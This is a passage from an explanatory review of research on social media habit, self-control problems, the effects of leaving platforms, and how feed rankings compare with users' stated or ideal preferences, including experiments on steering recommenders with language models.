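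In a separate randomisation, 60% of participants received a commitment device, a way to restrict their own later choices. They could set a daily time limit for each app, and changes to a limit took effect the next day. When a participant reached a limit, Phone Dashboard closed the app. Some participants could extend the limit immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all.

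Nobody was paid to set limits, but 89% of the group at some point set one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Over twelve weeks, the limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, though about half of that time went to other apps on the same phone. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks.

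People may cut down in return for the payment whether or not they have a self-control problem, so the reduction that remains after the payment stops is a sign of habit. The limits do little for people who already do what they planned, so a reduction under the limits is a sign of a self-control problem.

Participants understood habit well enough to predict correctly that their use would stay lower after the payment ended, but they did little to plan around it. A person who took full account of habit would have started cutting down before the payment began, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut down early by only about 12% of the amount that the researchers' model implies for such a person.

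### How 22 minutes becomes a third of use

The paper's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits reduced use by less than half that amount. The rest of the estimate comes from a model of how habit builds up, and its main steps can be followed using only the figures above.

In the model, use leaves behind a stock of habit, which makes later use more attractive and fades with time:

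next period's stock = ρ × (this period's stock + this period's use)

Each period is three weeks long, and ρ is the share that survives from one period to the next. The payment cut use by 56 minutes a day, and use was still 19 minutes lower in the next period, so each minute cut now leads to about 0.34 minutes less use in the next period. In the final period, use was 12 minutes lower. The 19-minute reduction in the period before accounts for about 6.5 of those minutes (0.34 × 19). The other 5.5 or so must come from what is left of the original 56-minute cut, which is about 0.10 minutes for each minute cut. Dividing 0.10 by 0.34 gives a ρ of about 0.3.

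The model treats a self-control problem as temptation, an extra pull that people feel at the moment of use but would not count in advance. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, slightly more than their twelve-week average, and the researchers assume that they removed temptation completely. Since an incentive of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, a straight-line calculation values temptation at 2.50 × 24.3/56, or about $1.09 an hour. A charge of that size would reduce use to the level people would have chosen in advance.

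Habit then multiplies the effect. If someone permanently cuts their use of an app by one minute a day, their shrinking stock of habit cuts it by another 0.34 + 0.10 + 0.03 + … ≈ 0.49 minutes. That further cut shrinks the stock again, and so on, so the total is 1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + … ≈ 1.96 minutes. Multiplying 24.3 by 1.96 gives 48 minutes, which is 31% of 153.

This last step is the weakest. If habit works as the model supposes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the experiment, reaching about 41 minutes a day in the final three weeks by the same formulas. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habit may respond differently to money and to limits. The evidence for 16% is therefore much more direct than the evidence for 31%.

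The larger figure could still be right, or even too low. People often extended the limits they set. Without extensions, these limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day across all apps, so 24 minutes may understate how much they had planned to cut. Most of the other assumptions the researchers tried gave a larger share than 31%, as did reweighting the sample to resemble American adults.

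The participants were unusual in other ways. They had answered a Facebook or Instagram advertisement that fewer than 1% of viewers clicked on, and they took part early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% said they were using their phones more than before. Hoong (2021) had earlier found signs of substantial self-control problems in a smaller experiment, but the 31% figure still rests on the 2020 data. In their policy brief *Digital addiction*, which uses that figure, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that short videos have since become much more common, which could have changed the size of the problem.

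The effect of self-control problems also varies widely between people. The researchers used the limits that people set to estimate how much of each person's use is due to these problems. In the 2026 brief, the estimate is less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. (The original paper gives 26% for the first group.) A recommendation system that treated everyone as a compulsive user would therefore be wrong about many people.

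### What the surplus time costs people

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, with the starting numbers used earlier, a user whose interest had already run out for 31% of the items would lose about 90% of the benefit of visiting, so the harm might seem enormous if a third of use is unwanted.

Allcott and colleagues reach a much lower figure, about 22 cents per person per day. They assume that the first surplus minute costs almost nothing, since the person was nearly indifferent to it, and that the cost rises steadily until the last minute costs the full $1.09 an hour. Over three weeks, at 24.3 surplus minutes a day, this adds up to $4.62, close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep the limits. Kleinberg and colleagues, in contrast, treat everything seen after the user has had enough as worthless.

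The 22-cent figure leaves out habit and any gradual effects of using social media less, such as finding more peace of mind over the following year or losing touch with friends. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss at about $20 billion a year across all American users. They also cite estimates that single platforms give Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, so people can use a platform far more than they planned and still be glad that it exists.

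### Whether using a limit proves a self-control problem

These estimates assume that using limits is a sign of temptation. Carrera and colleagues (2021) showed that people sometimes accept commitment devices to please the researchers, or because they choose carelessly. Phone Dashboard's users could have set limits for the same reasons. The surveys guided them through setting limits that matched the use they had called ideal, and encouraged them to set them.

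Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for weeks after the last survey, which is more than accepting an offer once. Participants who set tighter limits also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down.

The researchers' second test uses the payment. Suppose a woman expects to earn $60 from it. If she has no self-control problem, she should prefer an unconditional $60, because earning the payment means giving up time on apps she enjoys. If she wants a reason to restrain herself, she may prefer the payment, even to a slightly larger unconditional sum. In the experiment, 24% said they had valued the payment partly for this reason. Estimates of the self-control problems people recognise in themselves are even higher when based on these choices than when based on limits.

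People who have limited attention but no temptation to resist might also set limits, to help them keep track of time. Phone Dashboard warned users five minutes and one minute before closing an app. The random delays could help to test this explanation. If people needed only a reminder, those who could extend a limit at once should have cut down as much as those who had to wait. Allcott and colleagues are analysing the delays in separate work with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer.

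Delays may also make commitment devices more useful. If nobody can lift a limit, it will sometimes block a call for help or a message from a child's school, and people may abandon the tool. Most tools built into phones let people lift the limit at once, so they do little when temptation is strongest. A short wait lets people continue when they have a good reason, and may stop them when they have none if the temptation fades within two minutes.

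Only 5% of those who completed the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use, and the researchers excluded them from the experiment. Others may not have known about such tools, may have found them too easy to get around, or may have cared less about the lost time than their answers suggested. In the last case, the experiment exaggerated ordinary demand for limits.

People with a self-control problem may turn down a limit because they don't notice the problem and so see no need for help. Participants with neither payment nor limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, even though the survey had just told them their recent average. From this the researchers calculate that people underestimate temptation by about a quarter. A platform that only offered optional limits would therefore miss some of the people who needed them most.

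### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

Other experiments have paid people to stop using a platform entirely and then asked how they felt. The largest is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The team included researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, but the independent academics had final control over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

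The experiment took place before the American presidential election of 2020, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% were offered $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest were offered $25 to stay away for just the first week. Because both groups agreed to leave for at least a week, a difference between them is less likely to come from simply taking part in the study.

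Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. The table compares these results with those of an earlier experiment by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) and with the well-being results from the phone experiment. The surveys differed, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

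| What changed | How long | Improvement in well-being (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, earlier experiment | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 election | 5 extra weeks | 0.060 |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 election | 5 extra weeks | 0.041 |
| Payment for using six apps less | 3 weeks | 0.09 |
| Optional limits on the apps | up to 6 weeks | 0.04 (could be chance) |

The Instagram result is less certain than the Facebook result. It is statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers correct for the many other outcomes they examined.

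These average effects are small. The improvement in the election experiment is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The average psychological treatment in a review of 419 trials improved well-being by 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times the Facebook effect. In the phone experiment, the payment mostly helped people concentrate and avoid distraction, with no clear change in happiness, depression or anxiety.

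Some groups may gain more than others from leaving a platform. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, while the Facebook effect appeared mainly among people over 35. Allcott and colleagues did not plan these comparisons in advance, and the differences are only weakly significant, so they need confirmation. Heavy users did not benefit detectably more than light users, although one might have expected them to if overuse caused the harm.

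The experiment also mostly compares Facebook or Instagram with other phone apps, not with an evening with friends. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps. Those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way, and their total phone use fell by only 9 minutes a day. If TikTok and YouTube made people just as unhappy, the experiment would not detect it.

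The researchers also limited the study to people willing to leave the platform for $25 a week. This excluded people who valued it more, some of whom might have felt worse without it.

People asked for money to leave Facebook and then felt slightly better. This suggests that they had misjudged their own interests but doesn't prove it, because mood is only one reason to use Facebook. A woman who organises a football team there might feel calmer during her weeks away and still be right to want her account back, since her change in mood doesn't show how much the team should matter to her.

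### When nobody wants to leave alone

Her choice also depends on where the rest of the team is. An experiment that removes one person at a time leaves that person's friends on the platform, so it measures the harm of being left out as well as the value of the platform itself. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) call a product a collective trap if people use it mainly because others do and would be happier if it did not exist.

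The 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues summarises their results as showing that users place a positive value on social media when each considers only their own account, but that the total value is negative once harm to people who are not on the platform is included. To use invented numbers, a student might ask for $50 to close her account while her classmates keep theirs, but pay $20 for the whole class to leave together. She could give both answers sincerely and after careful thought, and neither involves a lapse of self-control.

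This changes how one should interpret the payments in the other experiments. If the student asks for $50 to leave, part of that sum compensates her for missing what her classmates are doing, so it doesn't prove that the platform is worth $50 to her. Better self-control would not help her either, since she would be worse off if she left while her classmates stayed.

The "Wait Until 8th" pledge among American parents deals with the same problem. Parents promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when most are about 14. The promise takes effect only when ten families with children in the same grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone.

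Collective traps and self-control problems may also make each other worse. If one person posts more out of habit, friends have more reason to visit, and some of them will form habits too. *Digital Addiction* leaves this out because it estimates what would happen if individuals changed while everyone around them stayed the same.

### From time on an app to the ranking inside it

None of the phone experiments changed how a feed ranked its posts. Phone Dashboard recorded which app was open, but not what was on the screen. Someone who spent 40 minutes more on Facebook than planned might have been scrolling through recommended videos, arguing in a local group or answering messages from family. A better ranking might help with the videos, but would do little about the messages.

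Experiments that pay people to leave a platform have the same limitation, because leaving removes the friends, the notifications and the ranking all at once. A small improvement in mood could mean that the ranking is harmful but the service is otherwise useful, or that the ranking is good but people would rather not need the service. The DVD records tell us more about ranking because they show the same customers treating different films differently, but Quickflix customers built their own queues.

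This gap in the evidence now also matters in court. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, in the first of thousands of such cases to reach trial. The brief by Allcott and colleagues proposes a way to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. When people think about next week, they will want to allow themselves more time with an engaging feature but restrict their time with an addictive one.

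Researchers could apply the same test to ranking. They could randomly assign people to differently ranked feeds, let them set limits for the following week, and see which feed leads them to set tighter limits.

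## Surveys and audits comparing what users say with what feeds show

To judge a ranking, researchers need to know which posts it showed someone and what that person thought of them. They can learn both through an audit, in which they copy real users' feeds and ask those users about the posts.

### Two feeds rated by the same person

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that covered the screen while copying the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-based feed. At the same time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from the user's reverse-chronological feed.

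Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order. About two tweets in ten appeared in both, so a typical participant rated 17 or 18 different ones. They judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet's author was, and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also reported which way the tweet leaned, whether it was hostile to the opposing side, and how it changed their view of the left and the right. Finally, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked if they wanted to be shown tweets like the one they were rating. Many took part more than once, and the study collected 1,730 pairs of feeds in total.

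The reverse-chronological feed is a useful comparison because it depends on whom people chose to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see anger in both feeds, so extra anger in the engagement feed comes from the platform's selection. The comparison is imperfect because Twitter's past recommendations had also influenced whom people followed.

### What engagement-based ranking added

Tweets in the engagement feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the reverse-chronological feed. Among political tweets, 62% in the engagement feed expressed at least some anger, compared with 52% in the reverse-chronological feed. Out-group animosity, meaning an author's hostility towards the other political side, was 0.24 standard deviations higher in the engagement feed. Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets in case readers had misjudged the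 authors, and the results were similar.

Readers also felt angrier after tweets from the engagement feed and thought worse of the other political side. These are reactions to single tweets, and an audit can't show whether they last. The researchers had predicted that the engagement feed would make people happier and less angry, because platforms want users to return. Readers felt slightly happier, but they also felt more of all three negative emotions.

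Participants slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted 65% of its tweets and 63% of those in the reverse-chronological feed, and rejected 13% in both. But they preferred the political tweets in the reverse-chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. They wanted 60% of these and rejected 16%, compared with 56% and 22% in the engagement feed.

These results show that engagement-based ranking was, by users' own account, very little better than a feed with no ranking, though they don't show that it generally gives people what they reject. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so the preference for it was clearer in their behaviour than in their survey answers.

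Predicted engagement may also not have been the only reason tweets appeared in the audited feed. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in participants' engagement feeds and 151 times in their reverse-chronological ones. During the study, the news outlet Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets. Musk denied this. If the allegation is true, participants rated some tweets that were in the feed because Twitter's owner wanted them shown.

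The low rating of political tweets has at least two possible explanations. People may dislike hostility, or they may dislike hearing from the other side. Among the political tweets that left-leaning participants saw, the engagement feed doubled the share that leaned right, from 8% to 16%. Left-leaning people made up 77% of the sample. (Right-leaning participants saw 21% left-leaning tweets in both feeds.)

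### A simulated feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that followed users' stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each user's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. They also tried a version that subtracted half a point from any tweet containing out-group animosity. The table shows how each feed differed from the reverse-chronological one, in standard deviations.

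| Outcome | Engagement feed | Stated-preference feed | Stated preference, minus half a point for hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Readers wanted such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

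The gains in the last row are so large because the researchers scored the simulated feeds with the same answers they had used to build them. A working system would have to predict those answers, and only a live trial could show whether people liked the result. The row still gives the largest improvement possible with these tweets if every answer were known in advance, and the engagement feed achieved about 6% of it.

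The stated-preference feed was less angry and hostile than the engagement feed, mostly because it removed tweets by the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 34% of political tweets in the engagement feed and 33% in the stated-preference feed, so participants were willing to keep hostility aimed at their opponents. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side.

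This makes dislike of hostility a weaker explanation for participants' low ratings of political tweets. They mostly objected to being attacked and to hearing from people who might attack them.

The version with the half-point penalty did better. A hostile tweet the user wanted scored 0.5, so it still ranked above one the user felt indifferent about. The penalty therefore only affected the order of tweets the user had rated the same. This still changed which tweets appeared, because participants wanted about 11 of their 17 or 18 tweets and the feed had room for ten. Attacks on the other side fell to 17% of political tweets, users' ratings did not fall, and the feed no longer tilted towards the user's own side.

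The researchers, not the users, chose this penalty. They decided that hostility is bad and used that judgement wherever users' answers left a choice open. The compromise is attractive, but it shows that stated preferences may not determine what a feed should contain, even when every user has answered every question.

### Faster choices and group bias

The simulated feed gave people more of their own political group. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) reach an apparently opposite conclusion about race and religion. They argue that people favour their own group most when they choose quickly, and that a system trained on quick choices will learn this favouritism even if users would reject it on reflection.

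Their model extends the logit rule to the choice of whether to click on a post:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(1 − bg)))

Here *u* is how much the user really wants the post, and *g* is 1 if the post comes from outside the user's group and 0 otherwise. The bias *b* is larger when people choose quickly. Suppose an outsider's post is worth 1 to the user and an insider's is worth 0.8. With a bias of 0.1, the user clicks on the outsider's post 71% of the time and the insider's 69%, so a system that ranks by clicks gets the order right. With a bias of 0.3, the outsider's post drops to 67%, and the system always ranks it second even though the gap is only two percentage points.

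Agan and colleagues tested the idea with 981 people who chose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. They randomly assigned each recommendation a name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. To rush half of the participants, the researchers gave them five minutes, told them this was not much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. The other half had 15 minutes and a clock that showed only minutes.

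Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. For unhurried participants the difference was 1.4 points, which could be chance. Recommendations from other groups succeeded about 18% of the time, so the effects are noticeable, although the estimates are rough.

The researchers then trained one recommendation system on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The system trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher on average than the rest, and the other ranked them about one place higher.

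A second experiment, with 753 white men, had less clear results. Participants showed no clear favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly larger for the unhurried group (0.8 points) than for the rushed one (0.5). Yet the systems again favoured the participants' own group, by 3.3 places when trained on rushed data and 1.9 when trained on unhurried data. Agan and colleagues explain that a system removes noise by averaging over many choices, and that ranking turns small differences into whole places.

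That explanation is uncertain because a system trained on one sample also learns that sample's chance patterns and applies them consistently. A clear gap in its rankings therefore doesn't prove that the people who supplied the data had a clear preference. The people the system ranks lower are worse off whether or not that preference existed.

### Facebook posts and Facebook friends

Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern on Facebook by comparing News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. People scroll through posts quickly but think harder before adding someone. In a survey of 300 users, reported deliberation was 0.22 standard deviations higher for adding friends than for scrolling through posts, on an index of nine measures.

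Researchers asked American users how much they wanted to see each post, and compared the answers with where Facebook had ranked it. The rankings generally matched the answers. But among posts that users wanted equally, News Feed ranked those from friends of the user's own race higher. The researchers found no detectable bias of this kind in People You May Know. They found the same pattern in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims instead of racial groups.

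This fits their theory but does not establish it. The two Facebook rankings differ in many ways besides how carefully people choose, and the researchers couldn't see how either one worked. For example, people may interact more with friends of their own race because those friendships are closer, and News Feed could reflect that pattern even if users had no hasty prejudice about individual posts.

### Why the two results on group bias differ

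Milli and colleagues suggest that users' political favouritism is partly deliberate. A user may be dismayed to learn that they overlooked a Black friend's post while scrolling, but happy to have skipped a post by a supporter of the other party, even after an hour's thought. Asking people what they want reduces a bias only if they don't endorse it.

The two studies also define groups differently. In the film experiment, the researchers assigned recommenders' names at random, so participants could learn nothing about a film from its recommender's group. Milli and colleagues sorted tweets by political content, so a tweet's group depended on what it said. Rejecting a film because of the name beside it is therefore a different kind of choice from rejecting an argument one disagrees with.

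Ranking by engagement may also show users more of some people and less of others. People often reply to political opponents to argue, and a ranking that counts replies will show them more opponents. If they scroll past a friend's holiday photo, the system will probably show them less of that friend. This could explain why Twitter's engagement feed increased left-leaning users' contact with political opponents while News Feed favoured the user's own race, though neither study tests this explanation.

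Some of the contrast could also reflect what people are willing to admit. Many Americans will tell a researcher that they don't want to hear from the other party, but few will say so about another race. If users overstated how much they wanted posts from friends of other races, News Feed would look more biased than it was. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about discrimination, and that the same dishonesty should have made People You May Know look biased too. This is a good reply if people are equally guarded about posts and about possible friends.

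### What people think should spread

People can also have views about what platforms should show everyone. Rathje, Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, surveyed a sample of 511 people matched to the American population by age, gender, and race or ethnicity. Respondents believed divisive posts, moral outrage and negative content tend to go viral, but generally thought divisive content should not go viral.

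This is hard to reconcile with the simulated Twitter feed, in which a third of the political tweets attacked the other side and users still wanted nearly everything. The respondents and the Twitter users were different people, but both groups may have been sincere. People tend to use "divisive" for what their opponents post. Someone can also enjoy a cruel joke about a politician and still think the country would be better off if such jokes did not reach millions.

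A company that wanted to follow stated preferences would have to choose which of these answers to use. Saying what should go viral is closer to voting on public policy, while the Twitter question is about the user's own feed.

### Curating a feed for an invented person

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build whole feeds. In an earlier survey, the participants had spent one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, having been told to react instinctively. They had then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to sources that the company NewsGuard rated as high-quality, but did not engage with them more.

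In the interviews, each participant chose one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Participants explained what values that person's feed should follow, then selected and ordered posts from a set of 15. Afterwards they compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by engagement on Facebook.

The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top, and most participants found them more satisfying. These feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than random orderings did. Participants often cited balance and accuracy when explaining their choices, while only five of the 20 mentioned entertainment. Unlike the simulated Twitter feed, the participants' feeds had about as much political variety as the engagement ranking.

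Kim and colleagues interviewed only people whose engagement didn't match how they had allocated their coins, and excluded the four who showed no gap, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are. The screening results don't help much either, because the criterion was easy to meet. People met it if they engaged with a low-quality post of a kind to which they had given one coin or none. With ten coins for eight posts, a person who spread the coins as evenly as possible would give six of the posts just one coin.

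The invented person was meant to keep participants from worrying about how their own tastes looked, but it also changed the question they were answering. A student who likes celebrity gossip may still leave it out of a feed for an undecided voter. The results are good evidence of what young adults think a responsible feed looks like, but weaker evidence of what they want for themselves.

Four participants did not follow this pattern. Two decided to think like a social media company and chose posts that would keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which news sources were reliable, so their feeds ended up close to the engagement ranking. People who want accurate news but cannot recognise it will not get it by asking for posts one at a time.

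### How far to trust the answers

Survey answers need the same scrutiny as clicks. The Twitter audit asked at least ten questions about each tweet, so a typical participant gave more than 170 answers in about half an hour. The researchers excluded 15% of completed surveys for failed attention checks, and the remaining participants may have become careless towards the end. Because the tweets appeared in random order, carelessness should have affected both feeds equally, so it probably made the differences between them look smaller and is unlikely to have created them.

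Wording is a more serious problem. A participant who agrees to see "tweets like" one about a flood might want more from that author, more news about floods, or more tweets in that tone. Participants in the audit could also say yes to every tweet, whereas the coins forced people to give up one kind of post to get more of another. Questions about anger and hostility may have made participants notice those qualities more than they would have while scrolling.

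Rating posts one at a time can't capture preferences about how posts are combined. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study put Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the reader would not see only one kind of content. A liberal who rates posts separately might reject each one from Fox News and still want a feed that includes some of them. This may partly explain why political variety survived in the curated feeds but not in the simulated Twitter feed. The man who watches videos until half past twelve could likewise approve of every clip but not want to spend the whole evening watching them.

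Users also cannot judge posts they never saw. The Twitter simulation drew only on each user's 17 or 18 tweets, about half of which engagement-based ranking had selected. Milli and colleagues point out that users might welcome civil posts from the other side, but that the pool may have contained few of them. Participants in Kim and colleagues' interviews could compare two complete feeds, but both were drawn from the same 15 posts.

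## Trials of recommendations built from users' stated or ideal preferences

The study of a simulated Twitter feed did not establish whether people are better off when a system acts on what they say they want. Several short trials have addressed parts of this question using news articles, posts and films.

### Recommending what people ideally want to read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. For each article, participants answered two questions on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later.

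The researchers set aside ten of the articles and trained models to predict a person's "now" and "later" ratings of them from that person's ratings of the other 42. The predictions were rough. At least 55% of the time, the article a model ranked first was among the person's top three, compared with 30% for guessing.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 posts and then received one recommendation from the other ten articles. They were randomly assigned to receive the article they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one. Both kinds of personal recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. The researchers compared the two kinds using the 2,504 people whose two predicted articles differed. For this group, the ideal-preference system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the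 actual-preference system was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

| Outcome | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
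| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the article based on their ideal preferences less but thought it did them more good. The system had to infer those preferences, so this is better evidence than a simulation built from known answers.

However, the experiment did not test engagement-based ranking, because both systems learned from what people said about themselves rather than from their clicks. The actual-preference system was also not very good at finding tempting articles. In the first group's data, its choices scored only 4 points higher than the other system's on actual preference, but 15 points lower on ideal preference. A platform with years of viewing records could probably find more tempting articles, so the gap in clicks might be wider in practice.

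The choice of articles also favoured a large effect, because the researchers selected the ten partly for the gaps they produced between actual and ideal preferences. The benefit was also self-reported and concerned only one article. Someone may feel better off after reading about pensions without saving any more money.

### An interview that produces a feed

People can also have wishes about a whole feed that they may find hard to put into words. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, built a chatbot that interviews users about the feed they want, starting with its purpose, then its topics, and finally the qualities of its posts, such as tone. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential.

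One participant had asked for news about "my community", so the chatbot asked which region that meant, and the participant said north-east Ohio. At the end of the conversation, the chatbot writes a full description of the feed, which the user can correct. A language model then discards clearly irrelevant posts and scores the rest against the description.

In the trial, 400 Americans first described a feed in their own words. Half then took the interview. The others wrote a second description using a structured prompt that told them to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what they wanted to avoid. Everyone then compared the top 20 posts from their first and second feeds, drawn from up to 20,000 posts on the social network Bluesky.

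Of those who took the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the feed from their own first description, and 23% were neutral. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and 50% of those in the other feed. The structured prompt made no detectable difference, with 33% preferring the second feed, 28% the first, and 37% neither.

The trial shows that an interview helps people describe a feed, but not that the resulting feed is better than one ranked by engagement, because no feed from a platform was included for comparison. People may also have favoured the feed they had worked harder on. The structured prompt is a partial check on this. Writing a second description did not by itself make people prefer the second feed, but doing so took less time than the interview.

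The interview seems to have changed what people wanted as well as recording it. People who were interviewed rated the posts in their own first feed lower than the other group did, perhaps because they had become more demanding. Many adopted the chatbot's suggestions, and some copied them word for word. Popowski and colleagues accept that people often form preferences during such a conversation. This may be how people reflect, but it also gives whoever writes the chatbot's suggestions some influence over the preferences they form.

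More detail did not always help. Some participants found the interview feed repetitive. One Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts from it, apparently because the extra requirements had diluted the one for Star Wars. The system also scored posts one at a time, so it could not follow requests to balance different kinds of content.

### Ranking by personal values

Another approach is to ask people what matters to them in life. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, including caring, achievement and tradition. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

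A language model gave each tweet a score from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value. Each user had a weight between −1 and 1 for every value, and the system added up the results:

score(post) = Σᵥ w(v) × s(v, post)

Here w(v) is the user's weight for value *v*, and s(v, post) is the post's score for that value. Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. An appeal for a sick neighbour that scores 5 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 points. A photograph of a new sports car that scores 0 for caring and 6 for wealth gets −3.

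In the first of two experiments, 141 people completed a 57-item psychological questionnaire, and the system re-ranked their Twitter feeds by one of their four highest values at a time. Participants then saw the re-ranked feed beside Twitter's own ranking, without labels, and picked the one they thought contained more of that value. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weight given to each value. They recognised their feed 73% of the time if they had moved one slider, and 62% if they had moved more.

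These results show that the system roughly follows its users' instructions. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not ask people which feed they would rather read or whether it did them any good, and someone could correctly identify the feed with more tradition in it but find it dull.

Values are also an imperfect guide to what people want to look at. A nurse who values caring for others above almost anything else may still want comedy after a late shift. Among the 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between their settings and their questionnaire results was 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match.

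The order of posts in these participants' feeds had almost no relation to Twitter's order, with a rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The figure is weak evidence for that, because an order unrelated to users' values, such as alphabetical order, would probably also have a correlation near zero with Twitter's.

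### Steering a recommender in ordinary language

Sliders limit users to the categories that a designer has chosen. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people type requests such as "Never recommend me war movies". Their method adds one term to the weighted sum that platforms already use:

score(user, item, request) = engagement score(user, item) + w × v(user, item, request)

The new term *v* estimates how well the item fits the request, and *w* sets how much the request counts. A large language model could estimate *v* by reading about every item, but it would have to do so again for every new request, which is far too slow for a platform with billions of items. Carroll and colleagues therefore do most of the work in advance:

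1. Language models invent requests and judge how well particular films fit them. This produced 220,000 examples.
2. The researchers train two faster models to imitate those judgements. One turns a request into a list of numbers, and the other turns a film into a list of the same length. Multiplying the lists position by position and adding the results gives an estimate of *v*.
3. The system computes the lists for all films once and stores them. A new request then needs only one run of the first model, followed by simple arithmetic.

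In an invented example with only two numbers per list, the first for humour and the second for cruelty, a request for something funny but not cruel might become (0.9, −0.8). A gentle comedy at (0.8, 0.1) would score 0.64, and a cruel one at (0.9, 0.9) would score 0.09. Real lists are much longer, and their individual numbers don't have such clear meanings.

Carroll and colleagues estimate that with ten million items and a thousand simultaneous requests, this takes at least 100 million times less computing than asking the language model directly. That is little enough computing for the system to use it when first retrieving candidates. If the system only used it to reorder a few hundred candidates, it could not show a user history documentaries that the first filter had already removed.

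Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a website where people rate films, spent eight minutes looking for films with the new control plus filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the filters alone. On a seven-point scale, their satisfaction with the recommendations was 5.7 with the new control and 4.9 without it, and they found the recommendations easier to control (5.4 against 4.4). They had already seen 5% of the films recommended with the new control, and 15% of those recommended with the filters alone.

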